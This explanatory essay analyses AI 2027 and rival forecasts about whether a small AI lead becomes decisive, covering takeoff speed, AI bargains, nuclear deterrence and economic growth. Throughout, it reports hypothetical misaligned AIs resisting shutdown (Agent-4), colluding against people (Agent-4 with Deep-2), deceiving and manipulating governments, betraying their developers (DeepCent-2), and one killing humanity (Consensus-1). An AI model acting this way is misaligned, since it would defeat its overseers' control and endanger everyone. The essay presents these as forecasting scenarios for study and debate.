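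The misaligned AIs get three-quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war. In November they put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid war deaths and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble. If refusing the deal meant a 10% chance of losing everything and a 90% chance of keeping all of space, accepting would make sense, leaving aside the war's victims, only to someone who values a quarter of space more than 90% as highly as the whole. Many people might, since a quarter is more than they can imagine using. A president who cared mainly about winning could easily refuse, so the ending depends on attitudes to risk as well as on who is ahead.

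The public sees the bargain as an arms control treaty. The AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space. It needs special chips, which take about a year to make. Governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power until the first chips arrive, at great cost to the economy. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a limit on the speed of AI progress replaces the ban on it. Humanity survives and prospers but can never reach most of the universe.

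### Why a close race might help

Veld expects a close race to have three main effects: companies hurry more, they release powerful AIs earlier, and the world has a greater variety of AIs by the time some of them become dangerous.

He considers the extra hurry harmful because it pushes companies to use their chips for capabilities instead of safety, but he gave it little weight in the story. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has no close American rival and still puts only 3% of its computing power into alignment, so a closer race could not reduce that share by much. This reasoning is reasonable for chips but less so for time, because a company with a month's lead could lose it by pausing even briefly. Elaris chooses the safer method at first and falls behind, as one would expect. It ends up ahead because the president shuts down its competitor's best AI and sells Elaris the competitor's chips.

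Companies with close rivals release their AIs early because they need something impressive to sell to attract customers and investors. A dominant company can keep its best AI to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. With early release, the public learns sooner what AIs can do and how they fail. Veld thinks this reduces both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a few people use it to gain too much power. In the story, anger over lost jobs and the hospital deaths makes the government respond more forcefully when it learns about Agent-4.

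One reader of the scenario doubted that four deaths would matter so much. He or she guessed that an AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people to change politics, and cited polls that ranked AI as the least important issue. But those polls were taken before most people had lost work to AI, and in the scenario mass unemployment comes before the deaths. There is more reason to doubt the quality of the response, because an angry public might get a badly designed law instead of a well-run test of two AIs.

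Veld is unsure whether greater variety helps, since it makes both aligned and misaligned AIs more likely. Suppose each project has a 30% chance of producing an aligned AI and a 70% chance of producing a misaligned one, independently of the others. With four projects, the chance of at least one aligned AI rises to 76%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI rises to 99%. If the projects all use similar methods and succeed or fail together, the chances stay at 30% and 70%.

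The value of variety therefore depends on which kind of AI would win. Aligned AIs have the advantage of telling the truth, since false stories usually contain flaws. They can also count on human support, at least if people work out which AIs to trust. In the story, this support gives Elara-3 the chips to catch up. Misaligned AIs can break laws, lie, and attack wherever attack is easier than defence, while an aligned AI may have to ask permission first. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

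Honesty may also help an aligned AI's developers keep it aligned. Elaris trains an early model to be truthful about its own behaviour, so its staff notice when the goals of later models begin to drift and can correct them. Veld calls this feedback brittle because other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty. In his story, honesty also helps governments. The American government makes better decisions once it consults Elara-3, while governments that rely on Agent-4 or Deep-2 get advice that slowly works against them.

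Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. He admitted a flaw in his own story, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He said he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do if one country stole an AI and gave it to its own AI to study, and he liked Veld's answer.

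### What the smaller lead cannot explain

Veld mainly changed how close the American companies are to each other and how Agent-4 reacts to being shut down. Separating the effects of these two changes would take four stories, one for each combination. *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending covers a dominant company with an AI that doesn't resist, and the four-way race covers close rivals with an AI that resists.

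We can sketch the missing stories only tentatively. If the companies were close but Agent-4 didn't resist, neither China nor any other country would get Agent-4's weights, and DeepCent would be left with Deep-1. The United States would lose only the difference between Agent-4 and Elara-3, so it would probably stay ahead. If OpenBrain were dominant and Agent-4 did resist, the government would have no Elara-3. It could fall back on Agent-3, but tests in Veld's story suggest that Agent-3 is misaligned too. Humanity would then have no trustworthy representative when the AIs bargained.

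So the smaller lead is part of the reason a good alternative to Agent-4 exists. Agent-4's resistance causes most of the upheaval, including China's period in the lead and the division of space.

Even Elara-3 is only partly due to the number of companies. Veld made alignment slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and Elaris benefits from NeuroMorph's safety research although the two are competitors. If all three companies had been as careless as OpenBrain, the president would have had nothing to fall back on. The American government is also more competent than in *AI 2027*. It tests the AIs quickly and gives up its best one on incomplete evidence, which a less capable government might not do however many companies it had to choose from. Agent-4 wins over foreign leaders in large part because of another change, which made AI persuasion more powerful.

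Veld also kept the timeline of *AI 2027*, which makes the two stories easier to compare. But the number of companies should affect the pace of progress. If three companies share the chips that one would otherwise have, each has fewer for its own research, and they repeat much of each other's work. However, competition could attract more investment. Veld leaves out both effects, so we can't infer from his story whether a closer race would bring superhuman AI sooner or later.

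The ending closely resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which also has a bargain between AIs. This surprised Veld, who had tried two endings without one and found problems with both. He couldn't tell whether the similarity reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination, since he had borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

### Short leads in slower futures

In the other counter-scenarios, a small lead matters less because AI progress slows. CFG's "Plateau" has most companies run out of good training data by late 2026. In early 2027 the top company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times as much computing power as any before it. The scenario's two endings differ in whether the training run succeeds.

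In the ending called "A bright winter", the new AI is only a slight improvement. Investors leave, several start-ups fail, and cheap models spread to phones and laptops. FrontierAI is still first, but its lead is worth little because nobody can improve AI much further.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the bet succeeds, but FrontierAI keeps its lead for just four months. Rival firms hire its researchers and learn the methods behind the breakthrough. OmniAI, a company known for open-weight models, then releases an AI of similar ability, with safeguards meant to stop people from retraining it for harmful uses. In December 2027 a group of researchers removes the safeguards. Criminals use the resulting models to attack businesses and city governments on a huge scale, and trust in digital news collapses. Governments eventually ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

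The harm in this ending comes from wide access to a powerful AI. A longer lead for FrontierAI would have delayed the harm and might have given defenders time to prepare. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the most dangerous AI belongs to the leader and few people can use it.

"Plateau" assumes that progress would be levelling off by late 2026, but Epoch AI's index of capabilities kept rising through that autumn. CFG's account of how a short lead disappears is more believable, since it only requires a few researchers to change jobs.

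*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a reply to *AI 2027*, keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions and changes the politics. A trade war sinks the economy and bankrupts most of OpenBrain's competitors, leaving OpenBrain close to a monopoly. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan to get its chip factories, and TSMC engineers destroy their own plant. New factories will take more than four years to build. China pools its remaining chips and steals American methods and weights, while the American president limits how many chips OpenBrain can use. By early 2027 DeepCent is slightly ahead with A1, a model somewhat better than the company's best human researcher.

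DeepCent can't do much with its lead. It expected thousands of copies of A1 to work like thousands of extra researchers, but the copies think too much alike. Together they resemble about ten extremely fast colleagues and triple the speed of research. At that speed, a two-month lag equals six months of progress at human pace, compared with 35 months in August 2027 of *AI 2027*. Without new chips, progress becomes very slow, and China releases A1 to help its economy.

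The timeline's author presents it as a semi-plausible alternative, not the most likely future. Taiwan had not been invaded by early December 2026, so at least the dates are wrong. The point about similar copies is more useful. Kokotajlo and Lifland also lower their multiplier slightly to account for lost diversity, and still arrive at about 25. If the loss were as severe as it is for A1, a country could gain or lose first place without dramatic consequences.

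Rudolf Laine's "A History of the Future" (2025) follows AI development to 2040, with several companies competing and none pulling far ahead. People mostly keep control of their AIs, but human labour loses its economic value, so power goes to those who own capital or control governments. A close race between companies doesn't necessarily spread power more widely. CFG's "Big AI" makes a similar point in one of its endings, "Silicon blackmail", where a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

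### Can the second-best AI protect people?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the most detailed argument that close rivals make the world safer. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI arrives quickly, but objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that this doesn't fit a world in which medicine has cured ageing by 2029. In his view, if the best AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-best should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect new diseases.

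Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, enough to stop any airborne disease known today. He expects software to favour defenders too, because developers with good AIs can find a program's flaws before releasing it. People could also use their own AIs to check what they read for manipulation. He doesn't claim that these defences would guarantee a human victory, but the risk of failure would give an AI a reason not to attack.

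Defence requires that the defenders' AIs are not far behind. Buterin thinks defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one project gets very far ahead. He therefore considers it risky for American companies to race for dominance in the name of safety, and he wants AI abilities to spread widely. He still favours slowing down superintelligence, and doesn't think speeding up the best AIs is good just because their developer publishes them.

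Kokotajlo reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and answered it point by point. He agreed that nobody should assume building one dominant AI is the only way forward. But he thought that in a fast takeoff, defenders who were six months behind would probably lose, because the leading AI could think of an attack they hadn't prepared for or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expected that aligning an AI would delay a company by more than three months.

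By Kokotajlo's numbers, a careful company that starts level with the leader and spends four months on alignment ends up four months behind, which is over his three-month limit. If it starts a month behind, like Elaris, it ends up five months behind. In Veld's story, the government closes this gap by shutting down Agent-4 and moving OpenBrain's chips. Without a government willing to do that, the projects may not stay nearly level long enough to help.

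Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that a six-month delay should be fine, because it takes years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. The race ending of *AI 2027* partly supports him. OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of 2027, but the AI doesn't kill everyone until mid-2030. A careful company six months behind would have about two years to build defences with an AI as good as the one OpenBrain had in 2027.

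But Kokotajlo doesn't expect such a company to stay independent that long. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy, join or crush their competitors, so nearly all new technology comes from OpenBrain and DeepCent. Misaligned AIs could then fund plenty of impressive defences and leave out the ones that would work against them. Davidson thought people could catch this by asking human experts for their own list of the best defences and comparing it with the AI's. Kokotajlo answered that OpenBrain's leaders would trust their AI by then, and that a few suspicious employees wouldn't be able to convince them. The two disagree more about people than about technology, and Kokotajlo has a fair case given the history of warnings inside large companies.

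Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

### Would the AIs work together?

Several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 do in Veld's story, instead of holding each other back. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another commenter thought one of them might do better by siding with humanity. For example, it might get 80% of the available resources for defeating two other AIs, instead of the third it would get by sharing with them.

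Davidson made this case in more detail. Any AI in the plot could gain by informing on the others, and people can make credible offers because they have courts and contracts they want to preserve. An AI that is already breaking the law and lying to seize power is a less trustworthy partner. He also noted that people needn't offer an AI most of the universe if it gets little benefit from more resources.

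Thane Ruthenis disagreed, arguing that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping its word, and that any tools it gave them to do so might have hidden flaws. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to offer AIs large shares of the future, even if this would save them, and that at some point they wouldn't be able to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. In Veld's story, human experts comparing Elara-3 and Agent-4 already can't judge this in October.

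The AIs have trouble trusting each other too. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would each like to cooperate for as long as it helps and then seize power alone. They cooperate only because neither can win without the other. If either had a larger lead, it would no longer need the other, so in this case being nearly level makes it easier for misaligned AIs to cooperate. By December neither the AIs nor the Americans can rely on the balance lasting, and they need Consensus-1 to enforce the deal.

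People can probably exploit such distrust while the AIs are only somewhat more capable than they are, so having several near-equal projects would be valuable early in a takeoff. Later, the number of projects may matter less than whether any of them has an aligned AI. The alignment researcher Abram Demski noted that even hundreds of companies might train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, in which case the AIs could all go wrong in the same way.

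### Are many-sided futures underrated?

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that forecasters pay too little attention to "multipolar" futures, in which there are many powerful projects. The essay invites funding proposals for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. It uses "unipolar" for futures in which one organisation or AI is in control. Most plausible stories with short timelines end with a single project in control, and many people also think this is safer.

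The essay accepts that multipolar futures have serious risks. More groups could carry out catastrophic attacks, any of them might try to seize power, and competition can trap everyone in behaviour that nobody wants. But it also lists dangers of control by one organisation. The organisation's values could become permanent, the struggle for its top positions would attract ruthless people, and a single accident or successful attack could affect everyone. A deceptive AI would have fewer independent people to fool. Rival countries might also attack before the project succeeded, and Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction of sabotage is based on this danger.

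The most specific proposals concern cooperation. Personal AIs could look for deals that benefit everyone involved, negotiate them and help make sure everyone keeps them. AIs that can read each other's code might trust each other where people can't. Governments could use similar methods for agreements between countries. If this worked, a world of many projects would be less likely to get stuck in a race, though the same methods would also help misaligned AIs make deals with each other.

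The essay makes a better case that many-sided futures are desirable than that they are likely. Their likelihood depends on whether projects that start close together stay close. Publishing, hiring each other's staff and training on each other's outputs can help keep companies close. The leading American companies were nearly level in autumn 2026 after years of intense competition, which is some evidence that close projects stay close, but AI had not yet sped up research very much.

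In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if AIs start to improve faster than exponentially, the ratio between the leader's capabilities and its rivals' grows, even if the lead is small at first. The worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithm that makes computing power a hundred times as effective, because whoever found it first could then find the next improvements before anyone else. This suggests that Buterin's hope that the second-best AI can protect people depends on steady progress.

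Projects can also disappear through mergers. Veld's story begins with four leading companies and has two by November, because Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph and the president moves most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris. Both mergers happen because a rival has pulled ahead. A close race may therefore be unstable once AI starts doing most of the research, even if no company gets far ahead at first.

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend that governments try to keep projects level. Their aim, quoted by Axios, is for companies in several countries to scale up "slowly and safely" instead of "racing each other in secrecy". The plan would prohibit rapid takeoffs driven by automated research and require companies to publish their training methods, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies in several countries could then reach comparable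 capabilities. A company slightly behind would have less reason to cut corners, since neither it nor the leader could suddenly pull away.

One reader of the announcement objected that so much openness would give everyone access to any breakthrough, including an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, as they did with military radar. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Finnveden pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would still have the algorithm and could each use it in secret. This seems a serious problem for both proposals, because limiting chips keeps projects level only as long as superhuman AI needs a lot of them.

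Anthropic has recommended almost the opposite. In a post, it describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to have arrived, and sets out what would keep America ahead of China. It argues that Chinese companies have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale copying of American models' outputs. If so, a stricter American policy could widen the gap. Anthropic would benefit from that policy. Its argument is about the gap between countries, and gives no reason to expect any one American company to pull far ahead of the others.

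### If adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and ways of working. AI faces similar delays because organisations must change their procedures, train staff and learn where they can safely rely on it. CFG makes the same assumption in "Plateau", where companies need years to build AI into complicated work.

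On this view, a lead of a few months hardly matters. Suppose one country has the newest AI but needs five years to put it to use throughout its economy and army. A rival that is six months behind in AI but needs only four years will finish half a year earlier. A government that wanted to stay ahead would then do better to help hospitals, firms and public offices use AI than to protect its companies' short lead.

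AI research may be the main exception. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without waiting for regulators or retraining a large workforce. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate suggests that such companies adopt AI quickly. A company's lead could therefore grow while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the idea that the leader could quickly use its AI to dominate other countries, since factories and armies take time to build and reorganise even if the research is finished.

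## When a lead becomes decisive

A lead in AI gives the leader power over a rival only if the leader turns better AI into better research, turns that research into weapons, factories or a way into the rival's computers, and uses these before the rival catches up or attacks. Most of the dispute is about the later steps.

### Takeoff compared with the lag

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard analysis in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a project has a decisive advantage if that advantage is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project that uses this advantage can become a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world. The leading project is more likely to gain a decisive advantage if it finishes its takeoff before the next project starts one, so its chances depend on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the usual lag between projects.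 In past races for strategic technologies, that lag was usually a few months to a few years. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States.

Suppose a takeoff lasts one month and the closest rival is six months behind. The leader then has superintelligence five months before the rival's takeoff begins, when every rival has roughly human-level AI at best. If the takeoff lasts ten years instead, the rival starts when the leader is 5% of the way through. Their takeoffs then overlap for nine and a half years, which gives other projects plenty of time to begin their own.

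Bostrom thought a single project would almost certainly be alone in front if the takeoff took hours, days or weeks, and might or might not be if it took months or a few years. He expected one of these two speeds but didn't rule out a slower one. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, gives his reasoning. An AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the AI supplies much of the effort itself, the effort grows with its ability, and Bostrom thought the difficulty would probably fall as well. The notes describe this argument as unconvincing.

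By this measure, *AI 2027* describes a middle case. Its takeoff lasts nine months, from March to December 2027, and DeepCent is two or three months behind for the second half. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, DeepCent already has an AI about as good as Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. So the lead is decisive only if OpenBrain can use three months to secure a decisive advantage.

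A three-month lead can give the leader new weapons first even if they take much longer than three months to build, because the rival has to build its own too. If both sides need a year to get from superintelligence to a working fleet of drones, the leader has its fleet three months earlier. But the rival can see the fleet coming and use that year to steal the designs, bargain or attack. Hacking avoids this problem because it needs no new factories. In AI 2027, American defence officials worry in August 2027 that a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in a cyberwar.

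### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition did not outnumber Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000–50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20–30 years in military technology, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

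The size of the technological gap is the lag multiplied by how much AI speeds up military research:

| Lag | Military research 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |

A tenfold speed-up is enough to turn Aschenbrenner's "healthy" two-year lead into a gap like the one in the Gulf War. OpenBrain's three-month lead would require a speed-up of about a hundredfold. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). If AI changes the world 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be, and 30-year leads have let states dominate others. He noted that the argument fails if secrets also leak ten times as fast. In *Review of Soft Takeoff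 Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offered an improved version.

In the race ending, DeepCent's three-month lag in November 2027 equals about 24 years of algorithmic progress at the human pace of AI research. That doesn't imply a gap in military technology like the one in the Gulf War. Agent-5 cannot develop a submarine detector 250 times as fast as people can, because someone has to build the detector and take it to sea.

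*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that important weapons could become obsolete within a few years. But the paper also cites Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, who thinks AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it, and that they struggle to do so.

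The Gulf War fits Danzig's point. The coalition had owned most of its advanced weapons for years and had trained people to use them. It also spent more than five months moving forces into the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the 100-hour ground war began. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could do little to stop this. China would be much better able to interrupt an American build-up.

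Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report's claim that a country with the only superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". Smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards, so their victory is poor evidence of what better technology can do alone. The comparison may still be a good one, since an AI could also look for allies, as Agent-4 does in the four-way race scenario.

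### What the leads achieve in the two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders expect Agent-5 to help the military win the arms race outright, but it never does. In early 2028, China's newest AI, DeepCent-2, is only mildly superhuman, but it recognises that Agent-5 is gathering power as it would in the same position. The two AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against people. Agent-5 then tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Each government responds by giving its AI more factories and control over its armed forces.

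By 2029 the United States and China both have huge arsenals of drones and missile interceptors. Their AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments believe Consensus-1 wants people in both countries to flourish, but it has inherited the goals of its two misaligned predecessors. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

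The three-month lead strengthens Agent-5's position but doesn't help the United States. A one-year lead would not have helped either, unless someone had used the time to find out what goals Agent-4 had. An outright American victory would even have removed Agent-5's best argument for being given more authority.

The slowdown ending is almost the reverse. OpenBrain has an aligned AI, Safer-3, but in February 2028 the company is only about eight days ahead of China, despite having five times as many chips. Safer-3 gives the president three options: hold back and let China overtake, race until America can crush China, or make a deal. The president chooses to race, reasoning that China may not go to war, and that if it does, there will probably still be time for a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

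The new robots take little time to design, but they still have to be manufactured, and converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 a month at first. By July neither side has won. DeepCent-2 then secretly contacts Safer-4, OpenBrain's superintelligence, admits that it is misaligned and offers to betray the Chinese government. Under their deal, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy peace treaty. Around 2030 the AIs organise a bloodless coup in China, and countries then join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

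The United States thus comes to dominate the world with a much smaller lead than it had in the race ending. It wins because its AI is loyal, while China's is willing to betray China in exchange for something it wants. If DeepCent had aligned its AI, China would have had a loyal negotiator nearly as capable as Safer-4 and could probably have secured a large share of the future. *AI 2027* is therefore weak support for the idea that a small lead becomes decisive, since the outcome depends mostly on an assumption about who solves alignment.

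### Could the AIs' bargain hold?

Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce the treaty. Together they design Consensus-1, an AI with orders to uphold the treaty above everything else, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace under international inspection. They don't have to find every hidden data centre, because once most of a country's machines run Consensus-1, a government that breaks the treaty has to fight its own machines first.

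Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a side that breaks the deal after 30% of its machines have been replaced. If each side started with 100 machines, the cheater would have 70 against 130, made up of its own 30 replacements and all 100 of its rival's.

But the sides in the slowdown ending are far from equal. If OpenBrain had 500 machines and DeepCent 100, OpenBrain could cheat at the same point and have 350 machines against 250. It would lose its majority only when both sides had replaced 40% of their chips. In general, if the stronger side has *k* times as many machines, it keeps a majority until the replaced fraction reaches

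(*k* − 1) / (2*k*),

which is always less than half. Chips are a crude measure of fighting strength, but the calculation shows that the weaker side has to accept a period of real danger before the arrangement protects it. DeepCent-2 might accept this because it expects to lose more if it waits.

In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the AIs would get this far. If Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent's AI, the weaker AI can't tell whether the successor they design contains a trick, so it might demand more than Agent-5 is willing to give. The work could also take long enough for human overseers to become suspicious. And an AI's values may be so entangled with the rest of its network that nobody can extract them and combine them with another's. Gatlen gives a 90% chance that doing this accurately for Agent-5 would take Agent-5 itself more than a year.

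He suggests a gamble instead. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in charge, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in charge. They could agree to a lottery that Agent-5 wins 80% of the time and its rival 20%, which doubles each AI's chance of winning. But something has to make sure that the loser is deleted, so the gamble has the same enforcement problem as the treaty.

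The objection about combining values applies mainly to the race ending, where Consensus-1 combines the values of the two AIs that designed it. In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 only has to enforce a written agreement, and building an AI to do that seems much easier for AIs that have already learned to align their successors. The problem of checking a more capable partner's work applies to both endings, but it is less serious in the slowdown ending, where the two AIs are closer in ability.

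### War, a deal or surrender

Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". They argue that the leading country's advantage grows by default until its rival can no longer resist. The rival will therefore push for an agreement while it still has something to threaten with, and may prefer to fight if it can't get one.

A leader who expects to become much stronger can't easily make a believable promise. Suppose a war today would give the weaker country a 30% chance of getting everything at stake, but would do it damage worth a tenth of that value. War is then worth 20% of the stakes to it, so it should accept an offer of 30%. But if the leader will soon have weapons nobody can resist, it can take the 30% back. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it means a growing lead can cause a war even when both countries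 would be better off with a deal. In the story, Consensus-1 solves this problem by making the promise hard to break.

The AI Futures Project's later plan, *AI 2040*, has a cruder solution that doesn't need superintelligent negotiators. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China would make progress reversible by letting each side destroy the other's new computing power if the deal broke down. Each country could install kill switches that its rival controls, or build its data centres in third countries. The United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the data centres without killing anyone or starting a world war. About 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. But the arrangement would do little about better algorithms, which a country could keep after losing the machines.

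The list of three outcomes also leaves out the possibility that nobody gets a decisive advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a future in which AI progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. In that case the rival has no reason to surrender and much less reason to fight. The leader might also hold back, as the United States did when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, though a rival could hardly rely on such restraint. So the claim is reasonable if takeoff is fast and one side stays ahead, but it isn't evidence that either will happen.

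### Nuclear deterrence

A country far behind in AI can still refuse to surrender if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the two national security researchers argue that AI probably won't remove this capability. Even if a first strike destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 5% could do unacceptable damage to the United States. A cyberattack on command networks might not be enough either, because some countries have systems that can retaliate without them.

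China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so 5% would be 30. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 400. In reality the chances are not independent. One submarine carries many warheads, so missing a single submarine could be a disaster for the attacker.

Aschenbrenner expects the leader to find submarines and mobile launchers with better sensors, sabotage them with tiny drones, and use robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If 30 warheads survived the first strike and the defences stopped 90% of them, three would get through. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to prevent even that. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, agrees that a large lead could make a disarming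 strike possible for the first time since the late 1950s. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that most leaders would want complete certainty before taking such a gamble, and that AI can't provide it.

They disagree partly about speed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to strike first to avoid being attacked. In reality, progress was slow enough for each side to protect its weapons in time. In their conversation with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could open such "windows of vulnerability" before other countries can adapt.

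A lead can therefore be dangerous before it is decisive. Lawfare warns that governments would take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. For example, they might order their forces to launch at the first sign of an attack, which makes accidental war more likely. OpenBrain's three-month lead looks far too short for a disarming strike that depends on new sensors and a fleet of interceptors, but Chinese leaders might not want to rely on its being too short.

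Nuclear weapons also protect a country only from attacks it can recognise. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government loses power to an AI that it trusts and has put in charge of much of its military, so the government has nobody to retaliate against. Deterrence is therefore a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's picture of military victory but a weak one to a takeover by AIs from the inside.

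### Factories and economic growth

A country could also become dominant by growing until its rivals no longer matter. The value of a short lead then depends on how quickly factories can build more factories. *AI 2027* estimates that robot industries would double in size about once a year by themselves, and somewhat faster with help from the ordinary economy. It bases this estimate on car factories, which produce their own weight in cars in less than a year. It also suggests that much shorter doubling times may eventually be possible, since some insects multiply in weeks.

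If two countries start with equal factories and one is three months ahead, the leader will have only 19% more industry if industry doubles every year, but eight times as much if it doubles every month. China has a larger manufacturing base than the United States, so it could be ahead in robots while still behind in AI.

A year is already fast compared with current construction times. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for building a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. But Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that superintelligent managers would convert existing factories, as many countries did in the Second World War. Conversion would help more with robots and drones than with advanced chips, which need specialised plants and machines.

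Tom Davidson examines the longer-term effects of growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same factor. But if AI lets a country turn its output into more workers, growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

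where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* sets the pace. The result becomes infinite at a certain date, so the equation can hold only for a while. Suppose one economy starts 1.5 times as large as another. Halfway to the larger economy's date it is twice as large, 90% of the way there it is six times as large, and at 99% it is 51 times as large.

Trade makes this harder because the countries that fall behind can grow together as a single trading bloc, so the leader needs more than half of the world's output. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share alone to about 70% if AI affected the country as the Industrial Revolution affected Britain.

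Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. If an American AI directed workers in a German factory to build robots, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. That would mean giving up a lot of trade, and democracies might not want to withhold technology from their allies. He thinks an American-led bloc that excludes authoritarian countries is more likely.

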